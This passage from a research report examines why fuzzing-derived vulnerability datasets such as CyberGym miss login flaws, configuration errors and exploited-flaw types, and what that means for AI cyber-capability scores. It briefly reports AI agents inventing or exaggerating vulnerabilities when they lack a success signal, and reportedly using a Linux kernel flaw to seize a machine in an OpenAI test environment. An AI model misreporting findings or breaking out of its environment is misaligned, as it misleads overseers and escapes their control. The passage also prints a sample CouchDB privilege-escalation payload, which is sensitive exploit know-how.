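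According to *Unleashing the Power of LLM to Infer State Machine from the Protocol* (2024), the network fuzzer AFLNet can test encrypted protocols such as TLS only until the two sides agree on keys, because it doesn't have the keys. The paper also notes that in BGP, which networks use to exchange routes, events such as routing updates change the server's state, so altering messages isn't enough to test all of the code.

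### What harnesses for servers leave out

Developers usually deal with these problems by testing only part of the server or replacing its network connection. The table shows what each approach tends to miss.

| Approach | What the fuzzer can test | Flaws it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Call one parser directly | How the server reads a single message | Flaws in message order, login, timers or several connections |
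| Replace the socket within one process | Several messages on one connection | Flaws that depend on real timing or on other processes |
| Run the real server with security checks switched off | Most of the server | Flaws in the login or encryption |
| Restore a snapshot of the whole system after each test | The complete server | Damage that builds up over many sessions |

Google's *make fuzzers* renames the `main` function of the web server nginx so that the program doesn't start normally, and builds a harness for HTTP requests instead. The harness doesn't start several worker processes, as nginx normally does.

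A README on GitVerse describes a more complete harness for the web-server library libmicrohttpd. The harness creates a real server object and sends the fuzzer's bytes through a pair of connected sockets, all in one thread. It runs about 20,000 requests per second with AddressSanitizer. Using one thread makes the results repeatable, but the harness cannot trigger flaws that need two threads running at the same time.

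A simple replacement socket can also behave too differently from a real one. Schumilo and colleagues found that many servers are written on the false assumption that one read never returns data from more than one packet. A fuzzer has to control how the data is divided to find this mistake. They also tried AFL++ with a widely used tool that redirects a server's network traffic, but report no coverage for eight of the 13 servers.

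Switching off security checks lets a fuzzer test more of a server. The blogger vegardno (2017) disabled authentication and encryption to fuzz the OpenSSH server with AFL. The fuzzer can then reach code that normally runs after login, but triggering a crash there on a real server may require a valid account. The fuzzer also can't find ways to bypass the login check, because the tester has removed it.

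### Which servers OSS-Fuzz tests

OSS-Fuzz tests some servers and network libraries besides nginx. The table gives examples, drawn from 2026 reports by Fuzz Introspector, harness files published by Google and libssh, Samba's *Oss-fuzz reproduction steps* and, for dnsmasq, GCVE's vulnerability record *osv-2026-98* (2026).

| Project | Purpose | What the harnesses test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | Remote login | Keys, signatures, options, the program that stores keys, and key exchange |
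| libssh | Library for remote login | Client, server, configuration files and lists of known servers |
| H2O | Web server | HTTP/1, HTTP/2 and web addresses |
| NGINX Unit | Application server | Text, time and WebSocket functions, and the HTTP interface for changing settings |
| Samba | File sharing with Windows | Among other things, decoding of remote procedure calls |
| dnsmasq | Name server for small networks | Among other things, a function that compares host names |

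The harnesses for libssh and H2O come closest to testing a server's actual exchange with a client. Many of the others test a component that would also make sense as a separate library. In January 2026, OSS-Fuzz reported that dnsmasq's host-name function read past the end of a buffer. The report names the harness file `fuzz_util.c`, which suggests that the fuzzer called the function directly. A direct call would not show whether an attacker could cause the same error by sending dnsmasq a message.

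A server can have a harness and still be mostly untested. In April 2026, Fuzz Introspector reported that the harnesses for coturn, which relays internet calls, had executed 30 of 188 functions (16%). Its March report for libcoap, a library for communication between small devices, showed 374 of 947 functions covered (39%). Both totals leave out code that isn't compiled into the harness programs.

OpenSSH has eight harnesses, and the one for key exchange had executed 450 functions by March 2026. But Fuzz Introspector's lists of files the harnesses reach don't include `sshd.c`, `auth2.c` or `session.c`, which belong to the server's start-up, login and session code. The tool also suggests ten more functions to test, but none are in those files, probably because it analyses only code that is already part of the harness programs.

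### A flaw that needs a two-minute wait

In 2024, researchers at the security company Qualys found a flaw in the OpenSSH server, regreSSHion (CVE-2024-6387). According to their report, *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024), it could let an attacker without an account run code on Linux systems that use the C library glibc.

*Bug 2294604 (CVE-2024-6387, regreSSHion)* (Benatto, 2024) describes a flaw in how OpenSSH handles login timeouts. If a client doesn't log in within a time limit, 120 seconds by default, the operating system interrupts the server and runs a function called a signal handler. The server may be halfway through updating its record of free memory when this happens, so the handler should call only functions that are safe to run at such a moment. OpenSSH's handler called others, including one that writes to the system log.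 A later change had reintroduced this flaw, which was first reported in 2006 (CVE-2006-5051).

A harness that sends OpenSSH a malformed key or message wouldn't find this flaw, because the attacker only has to fail to log in before the 120-second timer expires and hope that it interrupts the server at the wrong moment. A harness that waited for the timer would exceed OSS-Fuzz's 25-second limit and could run only 720 tests a day in sequence. The tester could shorten the timer or call the handler directly, but the handler would still have to interrupt the right operation.

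Even if the fuzzer triggered the crash by chance, the same input probably wouldn't crash the server again, so ARVO would probably have excluded this flaw, like other race conditions. A harness for the logging function alone wouldn't help either, since the function works correctly when the program calls it normally.

### Fuzzing a server as a sequence of messages

Stateful fuzzers are designed for programs whose behaviour depends on earlier messages. In 2020, Meng and colleagues released AFLNet, which they describe as the first fuzzer guided by both code coverage and server state. AFLNet splits recorded traffic between a client and the server into separate messages. When it resends them, it identifies the server's state from the status code at the start of each response, such as the 230 that LightFTP returns after a successful login.

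AFLNet builds a map of these states and the messages that lead from one to another. It then picks a state to explore, such as the one after login, and a saved message sequence that leads there. In the login example, it sends the user name and password unchanged, alters one or more of the messages that follow, and sends the rest as recorded. If the new sequence reaches new code or a new state, AFLNet saves it to alter again later.

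AFLNet found a critical flaw in the media server Live555 (CVE-2019-7314). A client is supposed to set up a stream before playing it, but Live555 unintentionally let clients go straight from the initial state to playback. After finding a sequence of messages that did this, AFLNet saved it and altered it until the server crashed. A harness that tests how Live555 reads one message at a time couldn't have triggered that transition.

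AFLNet depends on responses that reveal the server's state. *InterceptFuzz* (2026) notes that for protocols without response codes, someone has to define a code for each type of response before AFLNet can work. AFLNet is also slow. *APFuzz* (2026) cites measurements showing that most servers in a standard test spend more than half their time on socket communication. The tester also has to write a script that undoes changes to files and databases after each test.

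Nyx-Net, a fuzzer by Schumilo and colleagues, avoids much of this work by running the server in a virtual machine. It saves a snapshot of the machine just before the server reads its first input, and restores that snapshot after each test. It also replaces the slow network functions with its own.

For long sessions, the fuzzer can take a second snapshot partway through. Suppose a session has 120 packets and the fuzzer alters only the last 20. Running 50 tests from the beginning would require sending 6,000 packets. With a snapshot after the first 100, the same tests would require 1,100.

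The table compares Nyx-Net with AFLNet on five of the 13 servers in ProFuzzBench, a test set published by AFLNet's developers. Each fuzzer ran ten times on each server, for 24 hours each time. The figures are for the version of Nyx-Net that uses the second snapshot most often.

| Server | Change in covered branches with Nyx-Net | AFLNet, tests per second | Nyx-Net, tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
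| ProFTPD (file transfer) | +70.4% | 2.6 | 518.1 |
| Kamailio (internet telephony) | +47.2% | 4.1 | 624.6 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | +13.0% | 0.3 | 462.3 |
| Live555 (media streaming) | +2.1% | 7.7 | 105.4 |
| OpenSSH (remote login) | −0.1% | 23.6 | 830.2 |

Nyx-Net was much faster on all five, but speed didn't always lead to more coverage. On OpenSSH it ran 35 times as many tests per second without covering more code. Nyx-Net crashed six of the 13 servers, including all four that AFLNet crashed.

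Restoring the system between tests can also hide a flaw. In the medical imaging software DCMTK, AFLNet found a crash because memory corruption in the server built up over many tests. Nyx-Net cleared the corruption after each test, so it found the crash reliably only with AddressSanitizer or with frequent use of the second snapshot. With AddressSanitizer, it found the crash in less than ten seconds.

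The contribution of the state map is less clear. When Schumilo and colleagues switched off AFLNet's state tracking, coverage changed by less than 5% on every server, and AFLNet crashed the same four servers. *MultiFuzz* (2025) reports a similar pattern for its network fuzzer, which is based on language models. The fuzzer found nearly twice as many state transitions as AFLNet (163 compared with 84) but covered only 2.8% more branches. More transitions could still reveal flaws that depend on the order of messages, like the one in Live555.

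Fuzzing the servers in ProFuzzBench is also easier than fuzzing an arbitrary server. The benchmark's starting sessions are short, usually fewer than five packets, and according to *StateAFL* (2021), its developers removed sources of randomness from the servers. The results therefore probably overstate how well these fuzzers work on servers that haven't been prepared for fuzzing.

Better network fuzzers won't automatically add server flaws to ARVO or CyberGym, because OSS-Fuzz would also have to find those flaws with a harness that runs in a single process.

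### When the settings are the problem

A configuration error makes a system unsafe even though its code does what the developers intended. Examples include a router that still has its factory password, a private database that accepts connections from anywhere on the internet, and a backup program with permission to change every file on a server.

OpenSSH's login timer shows how a configuration error differs from a flaw in the code. Ubuntu's *What you need to know about regreSSHion* explains that administrators can avoid the flaw by setting the time limit, `LoginGraceTime`, to 0, which means no limit. The timer then never runs out, so the faulty handler never runs. But an attacker can now open connections and hold them open indefinitely, until the server has none left for other users. On an unpatched server, changing the limit from 120 seconds to 0 replaces a vulnerability caused by a programming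 error with one caused by the configuration. Ubuntu therefore recommends installing the patched version.

Fuzzing wouldn't record the second problem, because the server doesn't crash. ARVO couldn't include it either, because the administrator fixes it by changing a setting, which leaves no fixed version of the code to compare. Developers can choose safer default settings for future versions, but existing systems may keep the old ones.

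A dataset of configuration errors would have to preserve whole installations, including their settings, user accounts and network connections, as some multi-step network tests of AI systems do. It would also need a rule for what counts as a failure, because an open database could be a serious mistake at a hospital but intentional at a public weather service.

### Code flaws that appear only with certain options

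Other flaws are programming errors that appear only when a particular option is chosen, either when compiling the program, as with the SQLite extension missing from the OSS-Fuzz build, or when running it. Unlike configuration errors, these flaws can cause crashes, and developers can fix them in the code.

*Dissecting Software Graphs* (2026) notes that many OSS-Fuzz projects include command-line programs, such as FFmpeg and the XML tool xmllint, that work in several modes. Different options can make the same program execute largely different code, so a harness that always uses the same options may never reach some of it.

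Fuzzing every combination of a program's options quickly becomes impractical. A program with 20 on/off options has 1,048,576 combinations, and fuzzing each for one hour would take a single processor core about 120 years. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to choose which combinations to fuzz.

*PILOT* (2025) describes several of these methods. ConfigFuzz stores the options in the same input as the file, so an ordinary fuzzer can alter both. This suits a harness that receives a single byte array. ZigZagFuzz alternates between changing the options and changing the file. POWER selects combinations that differ as much as possible, but *PILOT* criticises it for producing many invalid combinations that make the program exit immediately.

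*ProphetFuzz* (2024) discusses tools that filter out invalid combinations of options before fuzzing. CarpetFuzz, for example, reads a program's documentation to find options that can't be used together. ProphetFuzz has a language model read the documentation and predict which combinations are likely to be dangerous. Filtering saves time but could also remove interesting cases, such as combinations that the documentation forbids but the program accepts, which the developers may never have tested.

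These methods could bring more option-dependent flaws into fuzzing-derived datasets if OSS-Fuzz projects adopted them. They wouldn't help much with unsafe settings that don't cause a crash.

### Flaws between programs

A system of several programs can also fail because one program accepts input from another without checking it properly. Firefox runs web pages in isolated processes with limited permissions, so that taking over one process doesn't give an attacker control of the whole browser. These processes exchange messages with a main process that has access to critical data. If the main process mishandles a malicious message, the attacker may be able to escape the isolation.

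Schumilo and colleagues adapted Nyx-Net to send Firefox's internal messages. The tool had to handle dozens of processes and threads and about a hundred sockets, many of them in use at the same time. The researchers found three null-pointer errors, and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, found two exploitable flaws while evaluating the tool. The researchers had tested only a small part of the messages because they didn't fully understand how Firefox communicates internally.

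This shows that fuzzing can work across several programs, but the three errors described still caused crashes. A sanitizer wouldn't have reported anything if the main process had read a message correctly and then granted a request it should have refused.

### One document, two meanings

A flaw in the database server CouchDB (CVE-2017-12635) involved no memory error. CouchDB stores each user account as a JSON document that includes a list of the user's roles. The role `_admin` gives a user full control of the database. Ordinary users aren't allowed to give themselves roles.

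Two programs handled a request to create an account. The main server, written in the language Erlang, received the document and passed it to a separate process, which ran a JavaScript function to check it. If the function found no forbidden roles, the server saved the account. An attacker could send a document like this:

```json
{
  "type": "user",
  "name": "eve",
  "password": "example",
  "roles": ["_admin"],
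  "roles": []
}
```

The document lists `roles` twice. JSON's rules discourage repeated names but leave open which value a program should use. JavaScript keeps the last value, so the checking function found an empty list. The Erlang server kept both and used the first when it later looked up the user's roles, so it treated the new user as an administrator.

The table follows the document through the system and shows what a separate harness for each step would report.

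| Step | Result | Result in a separate harness |
|---|---|---|
| The server reads the document | Keeps both lists of roles | No crash |
| The JavaScript process reads its copy | Keeps only the empty list | No crash |
| The checking function looks for forbidden roles | Finds none and approves the account | Correct decision for an empty list |
| The server looks up the user's roles | Finds `_admin` in the first list | Normal lookup, no crash |

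The mistake becomes visible only when someone compares the list that the function checked with the list that the server used.

Attackers could combine this flaw with CVE-2017-12636. CouchDB let administrators change some settings over the network, including the locations of programs that the server would start. An attacker who became an administrator through the duplicate roles could use these settings to run commands on the server's computer. Someone testing only the settings page with a genuine administrator account might have regarded the ability to run commands as a normal feature.

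CouchDB's developers fixed both flaws in versions 1.7.0 and 2.1.1. For the duplicate roles, they made the Erlang server use the last value, as JavaScript does. Unlike a configuration error, this flaw therefore has a code fix, but a fuzzing-derived dataset would have no crash for it.

A specially written harness could have passed the same document to both parsers, compared the roles in each result, and deliberately crashed the program if they differed. This is called differential fuzzing. Fuzzers often copy parts of an input, so one that started from a valid account document might soon have produced a document with a second list of roles.

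But someone would first have to suspect that these two programs could disagree and decide which differences matter. Two JSON parsers may handle very large numbers differently, for example, without any effect on security. The work grows quickly with the number of programs, since ten programs form 45 pairs. Comparing every pair could still miss a flaw that depends on three programs, or on a setting that only one installation uses.

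## How far the datasets differ from the vulnerabilities attackers exploit

Fuzzing-derived datasets lack login flaws, unsafe settings and other cases. This matters for a test score only if the missing cases make up a noticeable part of the target population. Nobody has a complete list of the vulnerabilities attackers exploit. Three public collections can stand in for one, but each has gaps.

| Collection | Size | What it represents | What it misses |
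|---|---|---|---|
| All published CVEs | 48,185 in 2025 | Flaws that someone reported and numbered | Flaws without a number |
| CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | 245 added in 2025, 324 in 2026 up to November 27 | Flaws that attackers have used, mainly in products common in US government | Unnoticed attacks, and many that other trackers record |
| Google's count of zero-days | 90 in 2025 | Flaws that attackers used before a patch was available | Unnoticed attacks, and attacks on flaws that already had a patch |

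### What each collection counts

The Stack reports 48,185 CVEs in total, about a sixth of them cross-site scripting flaws. According to Socket, over 10,000 came from Patchstack and Wordfence, two organisations that assign CVE numbers to flaws in plugins for the website software WordPress. WordPress is written in PHP, which OSS-Fuzz doesn't support.

CVE counts also depend on who assigns the numbers. Epoch AI (2026) notes that the Linux project gained the right to assign its own in February 2024 and then gave CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (Jericho, 2026) compares the CVE total with VulnDB, a commercial database that recorded only 44,146 vulnerabilities for 2025, and concludes that at least 4,000 CVEs don't represent distinct flaws. VulnDB also lists over 116,000 vulnerabilities that have no CVE number.

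VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks attacks, found that attackers had exploited about 1% of the 2025 CVEs by the end of that year. An average over all CVEs therefore mostly describes flaws with no known attacks.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited in its public Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. The catalogue had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reported another 324 by late November 2026, 45% more than in the same period of 2025.

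CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is far from complete. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025, while CISA added 245 to its catalogue that year. Garrity (2026) found that CISA's catalogue included only 23.7% of VulnCheck's exploited flaws in routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network.

Google's threat intelligence group counts zero-days, which it defines as flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. Its report for 2025, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), includes an attack on SonicWall's remote-access devices that shows how an exploited flaw can be missing from the other two collections. The attackers chained several flaws, one of which SonicWall had silently patched in March 2024 without requesting a CVE number, and CISA's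 catalogue lists only flaws that have one.

None of the three collections covers configuration errors on individual installations.

### Which products attackers target

The table compares Google's zero-days with VulnCheck's 884 newly exploited flaws. It combines some of VulnCheck's 21 categories to make the comparison easier. Content management systems, such as WordPress, are programs for running websites.

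| Type of product | Google, 2025 | VulnCheck, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems | 44% | 7% |
| Browsers | Under 10% | 1% |
| Network and security products | 23% | 23% |
| Other business and server software | 24% | 24% |
| Content management systems | Not given | 18% |
| Open-source software | Not given | 15% |
| Everything else | Not given | 11% |

The two lists agree on network and security products but differ widely on operating systems, partly because Google counts only zero-days, while VulnCheck also includes attacks on flaws that have been public for years. The shares also change from year to year. In the first half of 2026, content management systems made up a third of VulnCheck's 495 new entries, according to its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

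VulnCheck's 15% for open-source software understates the real share because VulnCheck counts WordPress and Linux, which are also open source, in other categories. The 15% also doesn't consist mainly of the kind of library that OSS-Fuzz tests. Cisco Talos reports that the most attacked flaws of 2025 were in React, PHPUnit and Log4j. All three are open source, but they are written in JavaScript, PHP and Java, and ARVO contains only C and C++ projects.

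Fuzzing-derived datasets cover a very different mix of software from the one attackers exploit. GNU Binutils and Ghostscript alone make up 13% of CyberGym, which has no tasks from Windows, Cisco's firewalls or WordPress plugins.

### A sample of 42 catalogue entries

CISA's catalogue doesn't sort its entries by type of product, and nobody appears to have published a comparison with ARVO or CyberGym. The classification of 42 entries below is this report's own. Four of the entries come from a July notice and five from a September notice (both CISA, 2025).

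The other 33 were added in 2026 and are named in news reports. Six are from February (Computer Weekly's *Flaws in Google and Microsoft products added to Cisa catalogue* (2026)), eight from April (Help Net Security's *CISA flags another Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN Manager bug as exploited (CVE-2026-20133)* (2026)) and three from August (SC Media's *CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (2026)). Four are from October (Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026)) and twelve from November (Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan* (2026)).

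| Type of product | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Business and server software | 24 | Mitel MiCollab, Zimbra, GitLab, ownCloud |
| Network and security products | 10 | Cisco, Juniper and Palo Alto Networks devices |
| Operating systems and their tools | 3 | Windows, the Linux kernel, sudo |
| Industrial controllers | 3 | Danfoss refrigeration controllers |
| Browsers | 2 | Chromium |
| Libraries that decode files | 0 | |

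The sample isn't random, and five of its entries concern a single product, MiCollab. Attackers have exploited libraries of the kind counted in the last row, such as libwebp, even though the count there is zero. An entry listed under a product may also be a flaw in a library inside that product.

The descriptions identify only three of the 42 flaws as memory errors. Charrier and colleagues describe a fourth, in Chromium's graphics code. CISA files it under "improper input validation", but the missing check led to an out-of-bounds write in a graphics driver. There may be more, because some descriptions give only the effect of an attack.

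The administration tool sudo is enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, but its entry wouldn't fit into ARVO either. The flaw lets an attacker make sudo load code from a location the attacker controls. This doesn't involve misusing memory, so AddressSanitizer wouldn't detect it.

### Which types of flaw attackers use

MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue of software weaknesses, published a larger comparison. Its *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* ranks the weaknesses behind 182 entries in CISA's catalogue and gives each weakness's rank across all CVEs. Both rankings combine frequency with severity. This report adds the last column.

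| Weakness | Rank among exploited flaws | Rank among all CVEs | Error that AddressSanitizer detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system command injection | 1 | 9 | No |
| Use after free | 2 | 7 | Yes |
| Out-of-bounds write | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| Missing authentication | 4 | 21 | No |
| Deserialization of untrusted data | 5 | 15 | No |
| Path traversal | 6 | 6 | No |
| Code injection | 7 | 10 | No |
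| Authentication bypass by another route | 8 | Not in the top 25 | No |
| Heap buffer overflow | 9 | 16 | Yes |
| Cross-site scripting | 10 | 1 | No |

In command injection, a program passes an attacker's text to the operating system as a command. Deserialization turns stored data back into program objects, and malicious data can cause it to run an attacker's code. Path traversal makes a program use a file outside the intended folder. Charrier and colleagues point out that command injection and deserialization often give an attacker reliable control without the complications of exploiting a memory error.

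Memory errors still matter, accounting for roughly 35% of Google's 2025 zero-days. Wang and colleagues defend CyberGym's focus on memory errors with a figure about twice as high, more than 70%, but it covers high-severity flaws at three large software companies, whether or not anyone exploited them.

Even among memory errors, the mix of bug types differs between the datasets and exploited flaws. Out-of-bounds reads rank eighth among all CVEs but don't appear in the top ten for exploited flaws. In CyberGym, 59% of the crashes are faulty reads. Some of these are reads of freed memory, which MITRE would class as use after free. A faulty read can also precede a write that is more useful to an attacker. But a dataset of exploited flaws would probably contain more writes.

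### Reweighting a test score

A different mix doesn't necessarily make a test useless. Pollsters who have interviewed too few young people can give each young person's answer more weight, and researchers can do the same with types of vulnerability. Let $w_c$ be the share of class $c$ in the target population and $s_c$ the AI system's success rate in that class. The overall success rate is then

$$S=\sum_c w_c s_c$$

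Suppose a test has 900 flaws in file decoders, of which a system solves 80%, and 100 in network servers, of which it solves 30%. The system's overall solve rate is 75%. If decoders account for a quarter of the target population and servers for the rest, the reweighted rate is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 30% = 42.5%.

This works only if the dataset's flaws in each class are about as hard as the flaws in that class that the dataset leaves out. If all 100 server flaws came from harnesses that test a single text function, a 30% result might be a poor guide to results on flaws in login or session code. Narrower classes reduce this problem but leave fewer tasks in each.

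Reweighting fails when a class has no cases. If a third of the target population consisted of login flaws and the test had none, $s_c$ for login flaws would be unknown because there would be no results to weight. Researchers who left the class out and rescaled the other weights to 100% would be assuming that the system does as well on login flaws as it does on average across the other classes.

### How little a score can determine

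Without such an assumption, it is still possible to calculate a range. The lowest possible overall rate is the one in which the system fails on every untested flaw, and the highest is the one in which it solves them all. If $T$ is the set of tested classes, then

$$\sum_{c\in T} w_c s_c \;\le\; S \;\le\; \sum_{c\in T} w_c s_c + \Bigl(1-\sum_{c\in T} w_c\Bigr)$$

Suppose the tested class is 10% of the population and the system solves 80% of it. The tested class then contributes 0.1 × 80% = 8 percentage points to overall success. The other 90% could contribute from 0 to 90 points, so overall success could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

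The range of possible success rates across the target population is as wide as the untested share of that population, so a higher score shifts the range without narrowing it. CyberGym scores rose from 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 83.1% for Mythos Preview. If CyberGym represented 10% of the target population, the range would have moved from 1.8–91.8% to 8.3–98.3%. According to Wang and colleagues, developers of several AI models, including Claude, Kimi and GLM, report CyberGym scores in the documents accompanying their models.

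The result also depends on the choice of population. If CyberGym represented all memory errors among Google's zero-days, the tested share would be 35%, and a success rate of 80% on that share would put the overall rate between 28% and 93%. But this overstates the test's coverage, because it treats a flaw in the Windows kernel as equivalent to one in Ghostscript. If the target population is the 42 catalogue entries and the tested class is memory errors that an OSS-Fuzz harness can trigger, the tested share may be zero, and the overall rate could then be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

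### Why more tasks don't help

Collecting more data is the usual remedy for an uncertain measurement. The table compares its effect in the 8–98% example with that of two other remedies. The second and third rows include the ordinary 95% margin of error for the tested class.

| What researchers know or assume | Lowest overall success | Highest overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Exact success rate in the tested class | 8% | 98% |
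| Estimate from 100 tasks | 7.2% | 98.8% |
| Estimate from 10,000 tasks | 7.9% | 98.1% |
| Exact rate, plus a rate of 20% in another class with 30% of the population | 14% | 74% |
| Exact rate, and the system does no better on untested flaws | 8% | 80% |
| Exact rate, and the system does at least half as well on untested flaws | 44% | 98% |

Going from 100 to 10,000 tasks narrows the range by only about 1.4 points. More tasks improve the estimate of $s_c$ for the tested class but provide no information about other classes. For example, Shi and colleagues built the CyberGym-E2E data pipeline to take new reports directly from OSS-Fuzz because they found that ARVO wasn't adding them regularly. These tasks are more recent and less likely to be in a model's training data, but they still come from OSS-Fuzz harnesses.

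Cases from a missing class help much more, even in small numbers. If researchers estimated the 20% in the fourth row from 50 tasks, the margin of error would be about 11 points for that class and 3 points for the overall rate, but the range would still narrow by about 23 points. The tasks would have to be typical of their class, which is hard to achieve when each one requires a working copy of a commercial firewall.

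The last two rows use an assumption that links the tested and untested classes, and any such assumption needs to be justified. The V8 results in ExploitGym count against the seemingly cautious assumption that an AI system does no better on untested flaws than on tested ones, because AI systems exploited flaws reported by people more often than flaws found by fuzzing.

The assumption that results carry over between similar kinds of software is easier to defend. Charrier and colleagues describe attacks on Quram, Samsung's proprietary image-decoding library. The attackers apparently sent malicious pictures over WhatsApp. When a Samsung service later scanned the saved pictures, an out-of-bounds write in Quram gave the attackers access to all the photos and videos on the phone. Quram is written in C++, and the researchers call the bug "quite shallow". An AI system that reliably finds such bugs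 in open-source image decoders would probably find some in Quram if it had the source code. The assumption is weaker for an outsider who has only the compiled library and must work out that WhatsApp pictures reach it.

That argument would justify generalizing a CyberGym score to vulnerabilities in proprietary decoders, but not to a missing password check in a firewall's settings page, which takes different skills to find and exploit.

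### Exploited flaws are also a selected group

This comparison may replace one biased sample with another, because exploited flaws enter CISA's catalogue or Google's count only if someone notices the attack, identifies the flaw and reports it.

Some attacks are much easier to notice than others. Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 zero-days in edge devices is too low, because most routers and firewalls can't run the software that detects intrusions on ordinary computers. They attribute the decline in browser zero-days partly to better protection and partly to attackers hiding more carefully. MITRE warns that attacks that involve authentication or slowly exhaust a server's resources may be hard to detect.

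Which flaws are recorded as exploited also depends on who is monitoring. VulnCheck placed deliberately vulnerable computers on the internet and saw attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws it added to its own catalogue in the first half of 2026. Only 12 of the 61 were in CISA's catalogue. Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress, was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495, so some of the growth in recorded exploitation of content management systems may reflect closer monitoring.

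The comparison also depends on how vulnerabilities are counted. A catalogue entry counts once whether attackers used it against one company or a million. Attackers may need to chain three or more flaws to take over a phone, and Charrier and colleagues say that such chains inflated their count for mobile devices.

Fuzzing also changes which flaws attackers can exploit. Exploited flaws may be rare in well-fuzzed libraries partly because developers had already fixed the ones that fuzzing found. An AI system that can find flaws of this kind would still be dangerous to users of a similar library that nobody fuzzes.

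Past attacks also reflect what human attackers found worth the effort. If AI makes memory errors easier to exploit, attackers may start using flaws they used to ignore, and the vulnerabilities they exploit would become more like CyberGym's. VulnCheck's data shows little sign of this so far. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, while the number of newly exploited flaws overall was 1.4% of the number of new CVEs. However, those 1,061 are publicly disclosed flaws, many of which developers could fix before an attack, and attackers don't publish the flaws they find with AI.

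These objections make the exact shares unreliable, but the classes are still missing from the datasets. Undetected attacks on edge devices would make the gap larger than the published figures show, while a shift towards memory errors would make it smaller. Researchers can allow for both by calculating the range for several populations. AI agents have reportedly already used one of the 42 entries, a Linux kernel flaw, to gain full control of a machine in an OpenAI environment, according to SC Media. OSS-Fuzz's harnesses don't test the Linux kernel, so that flaw couldn't have come from ARVO.

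## Whether scores carry over to other kinds of target

Mythos Preview's score of 83.1% on CyberGym measures how often it reproduces old memory errors through an OSS-Fuzz harness. Its success rate against a web application, a company network or a phone could be lower or higher. Researchers have now tested AI systems on some of these kinds of target, which narrows the range of plausible success rates for them.

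### Why a CyberGym score may be too high

A CyberGym agent gets the source code, an entry point and immediate crash reports, and the flaw it looks for is already public. Any of these could raise its score above what it would score against a product in use. The table gives a way to measure each effect.

| Possible advantage | Comparison that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Source code | The same flaws with and without the source |
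| Chosen entry point | The same flaws in a complete product |
| Immediate crash reports | The same tasks with the sanitizer's output withheld |
| Public flaws | Flaws published before and after the model's training |

Shi and colleagues compared models' results on CyberGym-E2E tasks from before and after each model's training cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5 found and fixed a flaw in 19.4% of the earlier tasks and 18.8% of the later ones. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six if the cutoff made no difference, so that result is inconclusive. The comparison also can't measure how much models benefit from having seen similar bugs in training. A new overflow in an image decoder may resemble dozens of published ones.

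The effect of crash reports is harder to measure. In 2025, Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, gave agents a set of web security challenges (*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*). Agents without a clear sign of success tended to report flaws that didn't exist and to exaggerate the severity of others. A CyberGym agent learns of such a mistake as soon as it submits its file.

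CyberGym also restores flaws that developers have since removed, whereas the results for curl show what a model may find in current code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. The project had already used several AI scanners, and its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than those tools had. Few projects receive this much scrutiny, so curl is probably close to the worst case for a model looking for new flaws.

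### Why it may be too low

An attacker who guesses a weak password, or reuses one stolen from another computer, doesn't need a memory error. CyberGym gives no credit for either method, so if a model often gets into systems this way, its score understates the danger. Showing this would require tests with user accounts, passwords and permissions.

The simulated networks in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) have some of these weaknesses, including factory passwords on network devices and passwords reused across services. In an exercise modelled on a technology company with about 20 computers, agents running Claude Opus 4.6 discovered 13 computers and took full control of 11 in just over four hours. That was the better of two sessions, and the network already contained malware from an earlier intruder. The count of 11 also doesn't distinguish computers taken over using a password from those taken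 over through a software flaw.

SC Media describes web challenges that involved a folder open to anyone, a mistake in how a site handled sessions, and a way to make a server reveal cloud credentials. Agents solved these in 30% to 60% of runs. At 30%, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success. Tasks that needed several runs cost about $1 to $10 in total.

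Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview also found ways to log in to web applications without a password or two-factor code, and to gain administrator rights without an account. Anthropic withheld the details because developers hadn't fixed any of these flaws when it published its results in April 2026. No one has independently checked these claims, and Anthropic couldn't confirm them with a sanitizer.

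Anthropic's SCONE-Bench covers another type of target, smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. It consists of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability it tested. This is also a company's own result, and it isn't directly comparable with the 83.1% on CyberGym because SCONE-Bench scores usually count a contract as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a system with a 50% chance of success on each one would solve 99.6% of contracts.

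### Simulated network attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. Its main test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as copying sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach the database, the agent must exploit software, steal credentials, move between computers and reverse-engineer a program. The agent has standard hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens.

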